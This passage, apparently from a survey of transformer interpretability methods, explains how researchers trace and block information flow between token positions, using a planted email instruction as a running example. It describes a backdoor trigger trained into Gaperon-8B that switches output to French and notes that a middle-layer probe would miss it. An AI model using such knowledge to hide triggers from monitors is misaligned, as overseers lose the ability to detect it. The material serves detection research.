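The next step is to decide how much each vector contributed to the sum. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, Ferrando and Voita define

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

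$\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) defines a vector as important if it lies close to the finished sum. The two pairs of vectors below show how this measure behaves. Each pair adds up to $y = (4, 0)$, so $\lVert y \rVert_1 = 4$.

| Pair | Vector | Distance to $y$ | Proximity | Importance |
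|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| First | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | (5, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | (−1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first pair, the importances match the expected shares. In the second pair, (−1, 0) cancelled a fifth of (5, 0) but gets no importance. Suppose (5, 0) came from the paragraph about the price increase and (−1, 0) from the planted sentence. The search would then miss the planted sentence where it was weakening the information about the price.

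The search itself has four steps:

1. Start with the state at the top of the last position's column.
2. Calculate the importance of every vector that went into it.
3. Keep the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and move down to the nodes they come from.
4. Repeat until the search reaches the input tokens.

For attention, Ferrando and Voita first remove the weak contributions of individual heads and rescale the rest, then add them up for each source position. Their experiments used thresholds from 0.01 to 0.04. An attention sink gets little importance even if its attention weight is large, because its vector is short.

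The threshold applies to one connection at a time, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along a route. With a threshold of 0.04, the search would keep a chain of four connections with an importance of 0.05 each, although their product is 0.000006. A threshold can also remove contributions that are small individually but large in total. If 32 heads each copy from the planted sentence with an importance of 0.009, their importances add up to 0.288, but a threshold of 0.01 removes all of them. Ferrando and Voita report that removing the weak contributions before adding them up made no significant difference in their experiments.

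### Names, years and everyday text

Ferrando and Voita first checked whether the search finds components that researchers had already identified by patching. One test was indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers had previously used patching on GPT-2 small to find a set of heads for this task, including some that detect the repeated name and some that copy the other name to the output.

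The routes contained mostly the same heads that patching had found, plus several others. These extra heads were also active when the sentence contained three different names, so they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita looked only at the difference between the two kinds of sentence. The comparison also showed that heads that read from the previous token, which the patching experiments had counted among the heads for this task, were important for both kinds of sentence and so are not specific to the task.

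The second test was the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Patching needs a second prompt for comparison, and the original experiments used prompts with years ending in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important with "01" as with other years. They argue that this makes sense because the model still has to rule out "00". When they used years ending in "00", the heads that earlier work had linked to the comparison became less important.

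Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the researcher's choice of prompt. But that choice also determines what the experiment tests, and their own method needed a second prompt to separate task-specific heads from general ones. Both tests measure agreement with earlier results. Ferrando and Voita did not change the routes they found to check whether the output changed.

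The method's clearest advantage is speed. It took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the names task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. The method also works on any text, so the researchers could apply it to ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B, a much larger model.

In 1,000 sentences from the web, some of the most important heads did general jobs. Some read mainly from the previous token, and others, in the lower layers, combined the tokens of words that the tokenizer had split. Different heads were important for code, languages other than English, and arithmetic. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for ordinary English text. A few heads were active for addition but not for subtraction, or the reverse.

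Ferrando and Voita also found a group of 826 tokens, 823 of which were the first full stop in a text. Attention heads and MLPs contributed almost nothing to these positions except in the first and last few layers. Later positions read from the full stop much as they read from the start token, so it acted as a second sink. This happened even when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Someone looking only at attention weights could have mistaken this full stop for an important part of the text.

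### What the method takes for granted

Information Flow Routes treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not account for a planted sentence drawing attention heads away from the paragraph about the price. The attribution graphs in the previous section have the same limitation.

It also simplifies the normalisation step, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the step non-linear, because $\sigma$ depends on every entry in the vector. Ferrando and Voita fix $\sigma$ at its value in the recorded run, which lets them split the result into separate contributions. In the real model, a source that adds a long vector also raises $\sigma$ and shrinks every other contribution at that position.

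The third assumption is that a vector close to the sum carries most of the information. The formula measures how much a vector contributed to the next state and treats all directions alike. Later layers may respond strongly to one direction and ignore another, so this measure may not match how much the vector contributed to the answer. For example, a short vector could determine the next word while a long one has no effect on it.

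An earlier tool, *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023), also draws a graph of a single run, but it labels each node with the word that the node's vector most promotes. For the sentence about Mary and John, its graph of GPT-2 small includes a head in layer 10 that ranks "Mary" last in the whole vocabulary and so works against the answer the model eventually gives. However, the graph keeps the connections with the highest attention weights, so attention sinks can distort it.

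### Later work

Because the search takes little compute, researchers can repeat it many times. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) applied it to 40 snapshots from the training of OLMo-7B, an open language model, and to the finished model. They used factual sentences, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", and recorded which heads appeared in the routes.

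The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. At first, most were general heads, which contributed throughout the sentence. The number of heads active only for the answers to particular facts grew from 11 to 99, and which heads these were changed often. Of the heads that were answer-specific in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only about 20% were answer-specific in both. There was plenty of time for change between the two, since the snapshot came after about 838 billion tokens of training and the finished model after 2.7 trillion.

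MLPs looked more stable, but Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may partly explain this. They treated each MLP as a single unit although it contains many neurons, and used a different threshold for MLPs than for heads. They did not compare the routes with patching because that would have taken too much compute for so many snapshots. They could not apply the method to Pythia, another open model with many published snapshots, because its attention heads and MLPs work in parallel.

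A newer method drops the assumption of fixed attention, at least within a layer. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, use integrated gradients, which gradually change an input from a baseline $x'$ to its real value $x$ and add up the effect along the way:

$$\text{IG}_d(x) = (x_d - x'_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_d}\, da$$

Here $d$ is one entry of the input. The contributions of all entries add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the whole change in the output. Suzuki and colleagues apply this to the attention heads, to the MLP, and to the layer as a whole, where $f$ measures how far the output vector has moved from its starting point. They recompute the queries, keys and attention weights at every step, so a source can get credit for changing where a head attends.

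They tested the method on BERT with 1,700 sentences from a standard collection. If the method is consistent, multiplying the contributions through the heads and the MLP should give the same result as measuring the whole layer directly. The average distance between the two results was 0.214 when the baseline replaced every token's vector with that of the position under study. When the baseline for the whole layer was a zero vector, the smallest distance was 0.769.

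Suzuki and colleagues caution against comparing whole-layer distances across baselines. The lower figure may also have little to do with accuracy, because when the baseline is a position's own vector, that position's contribution to itself is zero by definition in both calculations, so the two can't differ on it. When the researchers estimated the missing contribution for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.784.

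In one example sentence, contributions in the lowest layers came mostly from neighbouring words. Around layer 4, "The firm's drop in net" drew more on the distant phrase "a decline of 19%", and in the top layers contributions spread across the whole sentence. Suzuki and colleagues did not measure whether this pattern holds generally. Their method requires a lot of computation, and they have tested it only on BERT and only within single layers, not along complete routes from input to output.

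## Blocking connections to test a route

The methods in the previous section work from a recorded run. They can show that a head wrote a long vector to the last position, but not that the answer would have been different without it. To test that, researchers run the model again with something changed. This also avoids assuming that attention weights stay fixed, because the model recalculates them in every layer above the change. If a planted sentence reduces the heads' attention to the paragraph about the price increase, blocking the sentence may restore it.

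### Patching

Patching compares a clean run, which contains the information of interest, with a corrupted run, which does not. The researcher saves the internal states of the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run with one of the saved states put in. The result is usually a percentage:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100$$

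Here $y$ measures the output, for example the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 after patching, then patching this one state recovers 75% of the effect. Researchers can also do the reverse, putting a corrupted state into the clean run to see how much of the effect disappears.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) credits Vig and colleagues with introducing the technique in a 2020 study of gender bias. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to find where GPT models store facts. They replaced the subject of a sentence with random noise, then restored internal states to see which ones allowed the model to recall the fact again.

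Path patching narrows the experiment to one connection. It changes what one component receives from another and leaves the inputs to all other components unchanged. Darade and Thorat did something similar when they replaced only the keys and values that the output positions read from a single column.

### Attention knockout

Patching finds states that carry a piece of information. Attention knockout tests whether the information had to move between two particular positions, and it needs only one prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to study how models recall facts. To stop position $i$ from reading position $j$, they set the score to minus infinity in every head of a layer, before the softmax:

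$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\infty}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} = 0$$

Transformers already use the same device to keep positions from reading later ones.

The remaining weights still have to sum to 1, so they grow. In the example from the first section, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the first source changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. A knockout therefore also amplifies all the other sources, which matters most when the blocked source had a large weight.

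Blocking a connection in one layer is rarely enough. The information may have crossed in an earlier layer, in which case it is already in the residual stream at its destination, or it may cross in a later one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a window of consecutive layers, moved the window up through the model, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the original answer each time:

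$$\frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

A 60% drop, for example, takes a probability of 0.8 down to 0.32.

### How GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact

Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and they treated all the other words as the relation. They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 (48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers). The windows covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

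Blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the relation lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last position receives information about the relation first and then about the subject. The subject's information arrived in the same range of layers whether the subject came before or after the relation.

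Most of the subject's information came from its last token, the only one of its tokens that can read the whole name. When Geva and colleagues left only that token readable, the prediction usually stayed the same. They then checked which words the state at this position promoted. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 most promoted tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the MLPs at this position in ten early layers cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention there.

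Together, these experiments suggest that the model recalls a fact in three steps. Early MLPs add facts about the subject at its last token, information about which fact is needed reaches the last position in the prompt, and attention heads then copy that fact to the last position. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the correct answer above every other word. This share fell to 30% when attention from the last position to the subject was blocked.

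The effect sizes call for some caution. Blocking the first position lowered the answer's probability whatever token stood there, probably because of attention sinks. When Geva and colleagues left that connection open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, though the two peaks stayed in the same order. The effects also depend on the size of the window, and blocking the relation had no noticeable effect when the window covered only one layer of GPT-2.

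### Newer models and wrong answers

This account is based on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021, and later work confirms only part of it. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) finds that blocking the subject causes a similar drop in Mamba models, which carry earlier text forward in a running state and have no standard attention heads. However, the role of the early MLPs varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall in GPT and LLaMA models depended mainly on early MLPs, whereas in Qwen and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, switching off early attention layers also substantially impaired recall.

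Facts that appear in the prompt can take a different route from facts that the model remembers. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts such as a dog's name. Blocking the answer position from reading the question's subject ("dog") did not reduce the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. Blocking it from reading the name itself removed 59% of that benefit, but only in the last window, layers 23 to 27. The answer position therefore read the name directly from where it appeared in the prompt, and did so in the late layers. Since an email assistant also works with facts in its prompt, this result may be a better guide to its behaviour than the experiments on remembered facts, although the model is small. The same experiment was not possible in some layers of Qwen3.5-2B, because they merge all earlier tokens into one state and leave no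 single connection to block.

An answer can also be wrong even when a lot of information flows to it from the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied wrong answers in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association, because his name often appears near that city's, whereas a model that names a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about is guessing.

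Cheang and colleagues separated the two cases by blocking attention to the subject. If this shifted the output more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the mistake as an associated hallucination. LLaMA made 1,406 mistakes of this kind and 7,381 others. Information flowed from the subject about as strongly in associated hallucinations as in correct answers, and much more weakly in the other mistakes.

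Cheang and colleagues point out that their method of sorting the mistakes partly guarantees this result. But they found the same pattern when they corrupted the states at the subject and at the last position, which they had not used to sort the mistakes. They also trained probes to detect mistakes from the state at the last position. For LLaMA, these probes reached an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random mistake above a random correct answer) of 0.93 on the guesses but only 0.69 on associated hallucinations.

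So in the email example, strong flow from the planted sentence would not show that the assistant obeyed it, because an assistant that warns the user about the sentence also has to read it.

### Information that goes around the block

In the three-position model from the first section, the direct routes from the planted token had a total weight of 0.10 and the relayed route had a weight of 0.30. Blocking the last position from reading the planted token in both layers would therefore remove the direct routes but leave the larger, relayed route in place.

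In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes in an image and a question as one sequence of tokens. In all 36 layers, they blocked the answer position from reading the question, the image, or a random stretch of text as long as the question. The table shows how this changed accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items.

| What the answer position could not read | Question before image | Question after image |
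|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| The image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

When the question came after the image, blocking the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that information from the question could still reach the answer position through the punctuation and answer instructions after the question, which had already attended to it. The drop of 0.056 therefore measures only what the direct connection added to these indirect routes. Guessing would score about 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, so the block removed more than half of the model's lead over guessing.

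When the question came before the image, blocking the question had no effect. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer position makes little use of the question in this order. But the image tokens come after the question and can pass information about it to the answer position. The researchers also found that the states at the image tokens depend on the question. Blocking the image may therefore also remove information about the question.

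Researchers can find a relay by blocking the connections leading into it. For the email, they could block the connections from the planted sentence to the later paragraphs and to the summary's earlier words. If they blocked the connections to every later position in every layer, no information from the sentence could reach those positions, but the experiment would be almost the same as deleting the sentence. It would show whether the sentence affected the summary, but not which route the information took.

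Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, found relays in models that answer questions about videos. Information moved from the video to the question and answer options in the early and middle layers, and from there to the last position in the middle and later layers. They then kept only the connections that seemed important, about 42% of them in one model, and blocked the last position from reading the video directly. Accuracy on one benchmark was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the full model and 40.1% when they kept the same number of connections at random. This is stronger evidence than a knockout alone because it shows that the remaining routes are enough to answer the questions.

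### Parallel routes and compensation

Several heads can also carry the same information directly, so that blocking any one of them changes little. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) examined this in *Deneb-Vritra* using Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. When the researchers moved each name onto the wrong description, their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of 320 cases.

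Blocking the markers from reading the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%. When the names were in their correct places, the same block left accuracy almost unchanged (90.0% compared with 90.3%). Switching off the most influential of the 448 heads lowered the rate of following names by only 8.8 percentage points. Switching off the top 20 together reduced it only from 75% to 65% on kinds of question not used to choose the heads. Someone who tested one head at a time could therefore have missed this route.

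Khan and colleagues also found a route that seemed to have little effect because another outweighed it. They trained a version of Laya on options with changed names, and it then followed misplaced names in only about 11% of cases. When they blocked the markers from reading the descriptions, the rate rose to between 56 and 58% in the two models trained this way. Training had left the route from the names in place but made the descriptions count for more. Similarly, a planted instruction could reach an assistant's answer but be outweighed by the user's request. Blocking the instruction would then change little, although it might outweigh a different request.

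Compensation is harder to rule out than parallel routes. A later head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that now lacks the blocked head's output, so it may attend to different positions and supply information it did not supply in the original run. The small effects of single heads in Laya could come from parallel routes, compensation or both, and blocking one head at a time cannot distinguish between them. Blocking all heads over several layers reduces the problem, but heads in later layers can still compensate.

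### A trigger that switches the language

Kulumba and colleagues followed a route through several stages in Gaperon-8B, a model trained mainly on English and French. Its developers had planted a harmless trigger in the training data, so that when an English text ends with three particular Latin words, the model continues in French. Unlike an indirect prompt injection, the trigger works only because of that training. But it suits this kind of experiment because researchers know exactly what the source is and can easily measure its effect.

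The trigger consists of nine tokens, ending with the last token of the prompt. Kulumba and colleagues replaced all nine with random noise and then restored states from the clean run. Restoring every trigger position recovered nearly the whole effect, even at the lowest layer. Restoring only the last position did little in the lowest layers but recovered most of the effect after layer 7. The information therefore gathered at the last position in roughly layers 3 to 7. Many heads contributed, since no single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect and the top ten together recovered 20 to 25%.

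Reordering the trigger gave a clue to how the heads combine its words. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, the model preferred French for only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. But when they kept each of the three words intact and changed only their order, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time for every order except the full reversal. Fully reversed, it worked 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then combine the words at the last position. In that case, the ends of the first two words would be relay positions.

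From layer 8 to layer 30, the information stayed at the last position. Probes that could tell French from English classified the state there as English in many of these layers, particularly 17 to 26. Yet replacing that state with its corrupted version in these layers removed almost all of the effect. A monitor checking for French in the middle layers would therefore have missed the trigger. In the final layer, the MLP turned the hidden signal into a preference for French words, which accounted for about 62% of the effect.

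Kulumba and colleagues propose that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one the model normally uses for French. They could not confirm this, because they found no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29 to compare it with. They also found that everything passes through one position. Because that position produces the next token, replacing its state at the top of the model would remove the effect whatever route the information had taken. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where heads could still have read the trigger from its original positions but did not restore the effect.

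### Damage from the experiment itself

Changing a model's internal states can also produce states that never occur in normal use. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, the model produced repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense in six of ten test cases. They therefore repeated the main measurements, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of" instead.

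The versions with noise and with ordinary words agreed to within about three percentage points in layers 7, 15 and 31. In layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues think the noise left later heads with unusable input, so those heads could not build on the restored state. Using only noise would have made it look as if almost nothing had reached the last position by layer 3.

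Patching can also create states that do not fit together. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the output of a single middle-layer MLP, the model often moved further from French. They attribute this to the mismatch between the restored output and the corrupted states around it, rather than to MLPs counteracting the trigger.

Knockouts don't require researchers to choose a corrupted input, but they can still damage the model generally, as blocking the first position does, so researchers need to check what else changed. Abhinandan and colleagues checked with random text, and Khan and colleagues checked with the names in their correct places. When Khan and colleagues switched off the 80 heads that most influenced whether the model followed names, it followed misplaced names much less often. But its accuracy with correctly placed names also fell from 90% to 42%, so much of the improvement probably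 came from damage to the model. Blocking the connections to the names in layers 14 to 17 had a larger effect on the shortcut without this damage.

### Attention mass and causal importance

Knockouts can also test whether the connections with the most attention are the ones that matter. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) did this with an artificial input in *Progressive Cramming*. They searched for a single vector that would make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a whole passage word for word, then placed the vector in front of the original passage. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the model scored 62% with the passage alone and 41% with the vector added.

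The vector attracted 20 to 60% of the attention in some layers, mostly late ones, so it might have done harm by drawing attention away from the text. Tarasov and colleagues blocked all positions from reading the vector, one layer at a time. Blocking in the late layers that gave it the most attention barely changed the accuracy or the model's ability to reproduce the passage, but blocking in the earliest layers sharply reduced that ability.

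Parallel routes could explain why blocking a single late layer had little effect, so Tarasov and colleagues also blocked many layers at once. When they started from the bottom, accuracy returned to normal once they had blocked the first several layers. When they started from the top, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers, so the late layers did not cause the harm, even together. They found the same pattern in two other models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

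A vector optimised to reproduce a passage may behave differently from ordinary text. Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison with normal words and found that attention predicted the effect of an intervention better for groups of layers than for individual heads. Across 13 windows of four layers, attention from the markers to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking those connections. The windows overlapped, so this figure rests on fewer than 13 independent measurements. Across the 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and the effect of switching it off was 0.01.

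## Why a head reads from one position and not another

Blocking a connection can show that an answer depended on it, but not why an attention head read from that position. Suppose a knockout shows that the email's summary depends on a head that reads from the planted sentence. The head may read from that sentence because it looks like an instruction, because it mentions the price increase, or because the head usually reads from the end of a text. Researchers find out which by breaking down the attention score the head gave the sentence.

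### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A sparse autoencoder can describe the states at the reading position and at the source as sums of features, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $e$ for whatever the features miss:

$$x_i = \sum_a z_a f_a + b + e_i \qquad\qquad x_j = \sum_c y_c f_c + b + e_j$$

Here $f$ is a feature's direction, and $z$ and $y$ are the features' activations at the two positions. The score multiplies the two states through the QK circuit, so it splits into one term for every pair of features:

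$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_a \sum_c z_a\, y_c\,\big(f_a W_Q W_K^{\top} f_c^{\top}\big) + \text{terms with } b \text{ and } e$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a similar formula. The part in brackets depends only on the model's weights and the features' directions, so it is the same for every prompt. The activations determine how much each pair of features counts in a particular text.

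The table shows how this might look for a head that reads from the paragraph about the price increase. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the scaling factor, the bias and the error.

| Feature at the reading position | Feature at the source | Activations | Weight of the pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writing a summary | price change | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| writing a summary | small print | 2 and 1 | −1 | −2 |
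| money | price change | 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| money | small print | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a score of 4. Having 50 active features at each position would give 2,500 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention with rules that name one feature at each position, but cautions that the score may depend on a balance of many positive and negative pairs.

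### QK attributions and head loadings

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls these terms QK attributions. It uses them to explain attention weights, which attribution graphs hold fixed.

An arrow in such a graph can combine the work of several heads, so the researchers first need to know which heads to explain. They calculate each head's share of an arrow, called its head loading:

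$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_s W_V^h W_O^h v_t^{\top}\big)\,\alpha^h_{ts}$$

The source and target features have activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and directions $v_s$ and $v_t$. The part in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $\alpha^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's.

This formula covers one head at a time, but information can pass between features many layers apart through a huge number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew arrows only between neighbouring layers. However, effects through MLPs are then no longer linear, so some arrows may hold only for the prompt under study.

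The full procedure has four steps:

1. Find the arrows between positions that matter for the output.
2. Use head loadings to identify the heads behind those arrows.
3. List the largest feature pairs in those heads' scores.
4. Strengthen or weaken one of the features in the heads' queries or keys, and check whether the attention and the output change.

### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues returned to the text about Aunt Sally, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name after a second "Aunt". They found that a small set of heads carried the name there from the earlier "Sally". These heads scored earlier positions on both whether they held a name and whether it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The second part of the score works only if the "Sally" position already holds information about the word before it. Other heads had supplied this information earlier, by matching a "first name" feature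 at "Sally" with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the previous token. These two stages form the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had found in small models, except that here the match is partly on meaning.

To test this, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They weakened the features at "Sally" that stood for the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in these heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. With only the keys changed, the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had read from its position, so the result is good evidence that these features helped direct them there.

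The number of heads is large for such a simple completion. Kamath and colleagues suspect that other heads compensated for the change. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect. The remaining heads probably do similar work in parallel.

A head can also have several independent reasons to read from a position. For example, when the aunt in a text was called Mary Sue and the text broke off after "Aunt Mary", one match linked "Mary" to the token after the earlier "Mary". A separate match linked features for the names of aunts and uncles. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little. Kamath and colleagues did not examine the effect of position, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts.

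Features at the reading position can be just as important. Given a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (big). Weakening the "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made it predict synonyms of "petit" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in a model with sparser attention, where a few heads read from a word for "large" and turn its features into features for "small".

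### Right answers and yellow bananas

QK attributions also partly explain how the model singled out option B, 1945, in the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The heads that carried the answer had high scores for positions with a "correct answer" feature. The query-side bias contributed to these scores, so the heads tend to read from correct answers in any context. This tendency was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

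Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" feature in the keys for option B and, in further runs, added it to the keys for option A or C. The model's answer changed in line with their explanation. They could not fully explain where the feature came from. It drew on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence of the expected mechanism, in which the model recalls that bananas are yellow and compares that with the colour in the question. In both cases, heads at the colour word read from "banana", and the features they used there differed only slightly.

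The main difference was which heads did the reading. One group, called concordance heads, gave "banana" a higher score when the colour was yellow and a lower score when it was red. Discordance heads did the reverse. Concordance heads then wrote a feature for plausible properties, and discordance heads wrote one for statements that do not fit.

For the question about a yellow banana, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then read less from "banana", the discordance heads read more from it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also reverse the answer. The same heads helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model first computed the answer.

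In this example, the QK circuit compares the colour with the fruit. A list of positions that contributed to the answer would include "banana" for both questions but would not show the comparison.

### The same heads on other prompts

An explanation based on one prompt may describe only part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined heads from the same model across a wide range of text. One of them is relevant to the rhyming couplet, where researchers could not explain why later heads read from the line break. In a poem that rhymes "dream" with "gleam", this head reads from the line break after "dream" when it reaches "gleam". The strongest feature pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, which makes a new line more likely. This explains why a head might read from a line break,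 but not how the model retrieves a planned word.

Another head, known from earlier work for measuring line length, also connects the parts of split words and years. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head reads from "1" when it reaches "776". QK attributions correctly explained individual examples, but they suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

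Another head attends to places that do not fit with the others in a sentence. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in the same country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head read more from the foreign city than from any other city.

It was sometimes hard to explain from the words alone why the same head read from a particular position. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it read from the word "a" when it reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The position of "a" was a relay, and the information it held also influenced which position a later head read from. A planted sentence could redirect attention in the same way, by changing the keys of later positions.

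### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a position's score, but the softmax computes its weight by comparing that score with the scores of other positions. In the table above, the price paragraph had a score of 4. If the only other position has a score of 2, the head gives the price paragraph 88% of its weight. If a planted sentence with a score of 6 is then added, the price paragraph's share drops to 12%. Its own score and feature pairs are unchanged, so examining that paragraph alone would not explain the drop.

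A head could follow the rule "read from A if it is present, otherwise from B" by giving A a higher score than B. Studying one pair of positions at a time would not reveal this rule. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, but they have to look for such effects by hand. Luger and colleagues describe the same limitation.

### Attention-causal communication

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take this competition into account. Their method, ACC++, improves on an earlier one called attention-causal communication. It looks for the smallest set of signals it can find that made a head attend from one position to another. It needs no sparse autoencoder, because it takes its directions from the head's own weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the QK matrix into pairs of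 directions:

$$W_Q W_K^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top} \qquad\qquad x_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction at the reading position, $v_k$ is the matching direction at the source, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. The terms add up exactly to the score before scaling. Many models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, and ACC++ adjusts the states so that one set of directions still works for the whole head.

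These directions might not correspond to anything the model represents. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small artificial model whose single head had to respond to one particular pair of features. The strongest pair of directions lined up with those features. They also proved that the match is exact if features point evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, where the true features are unknown, they could confirm only an indirect prediction, that a few directions account for most of a score.

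ACC++ works backwards from the output as follows:

1. Choose a head that affects the output and a source position to which it gives a high attention weight.
2. Split the state at the reading position into the vectors that earlier heads, MLPs and the input token wrote there.
3. Separate each vector into its parts along the directions $u_k$. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
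4. Estimate how much each candidate contributed to the attention weight.
5. Remove the candidates one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, and recalculate the weight until it falls below a threshold.
6. Do the same on the source side with the directions $v_k$, then repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that wrote the selected signals.

Step 4 uses integrated gradients, here with the scores growing from zero to their real values. If candidate $m$ adds $c_{ml}$ to the score of position $l$, its contribution to the attention weight on position $j$ is

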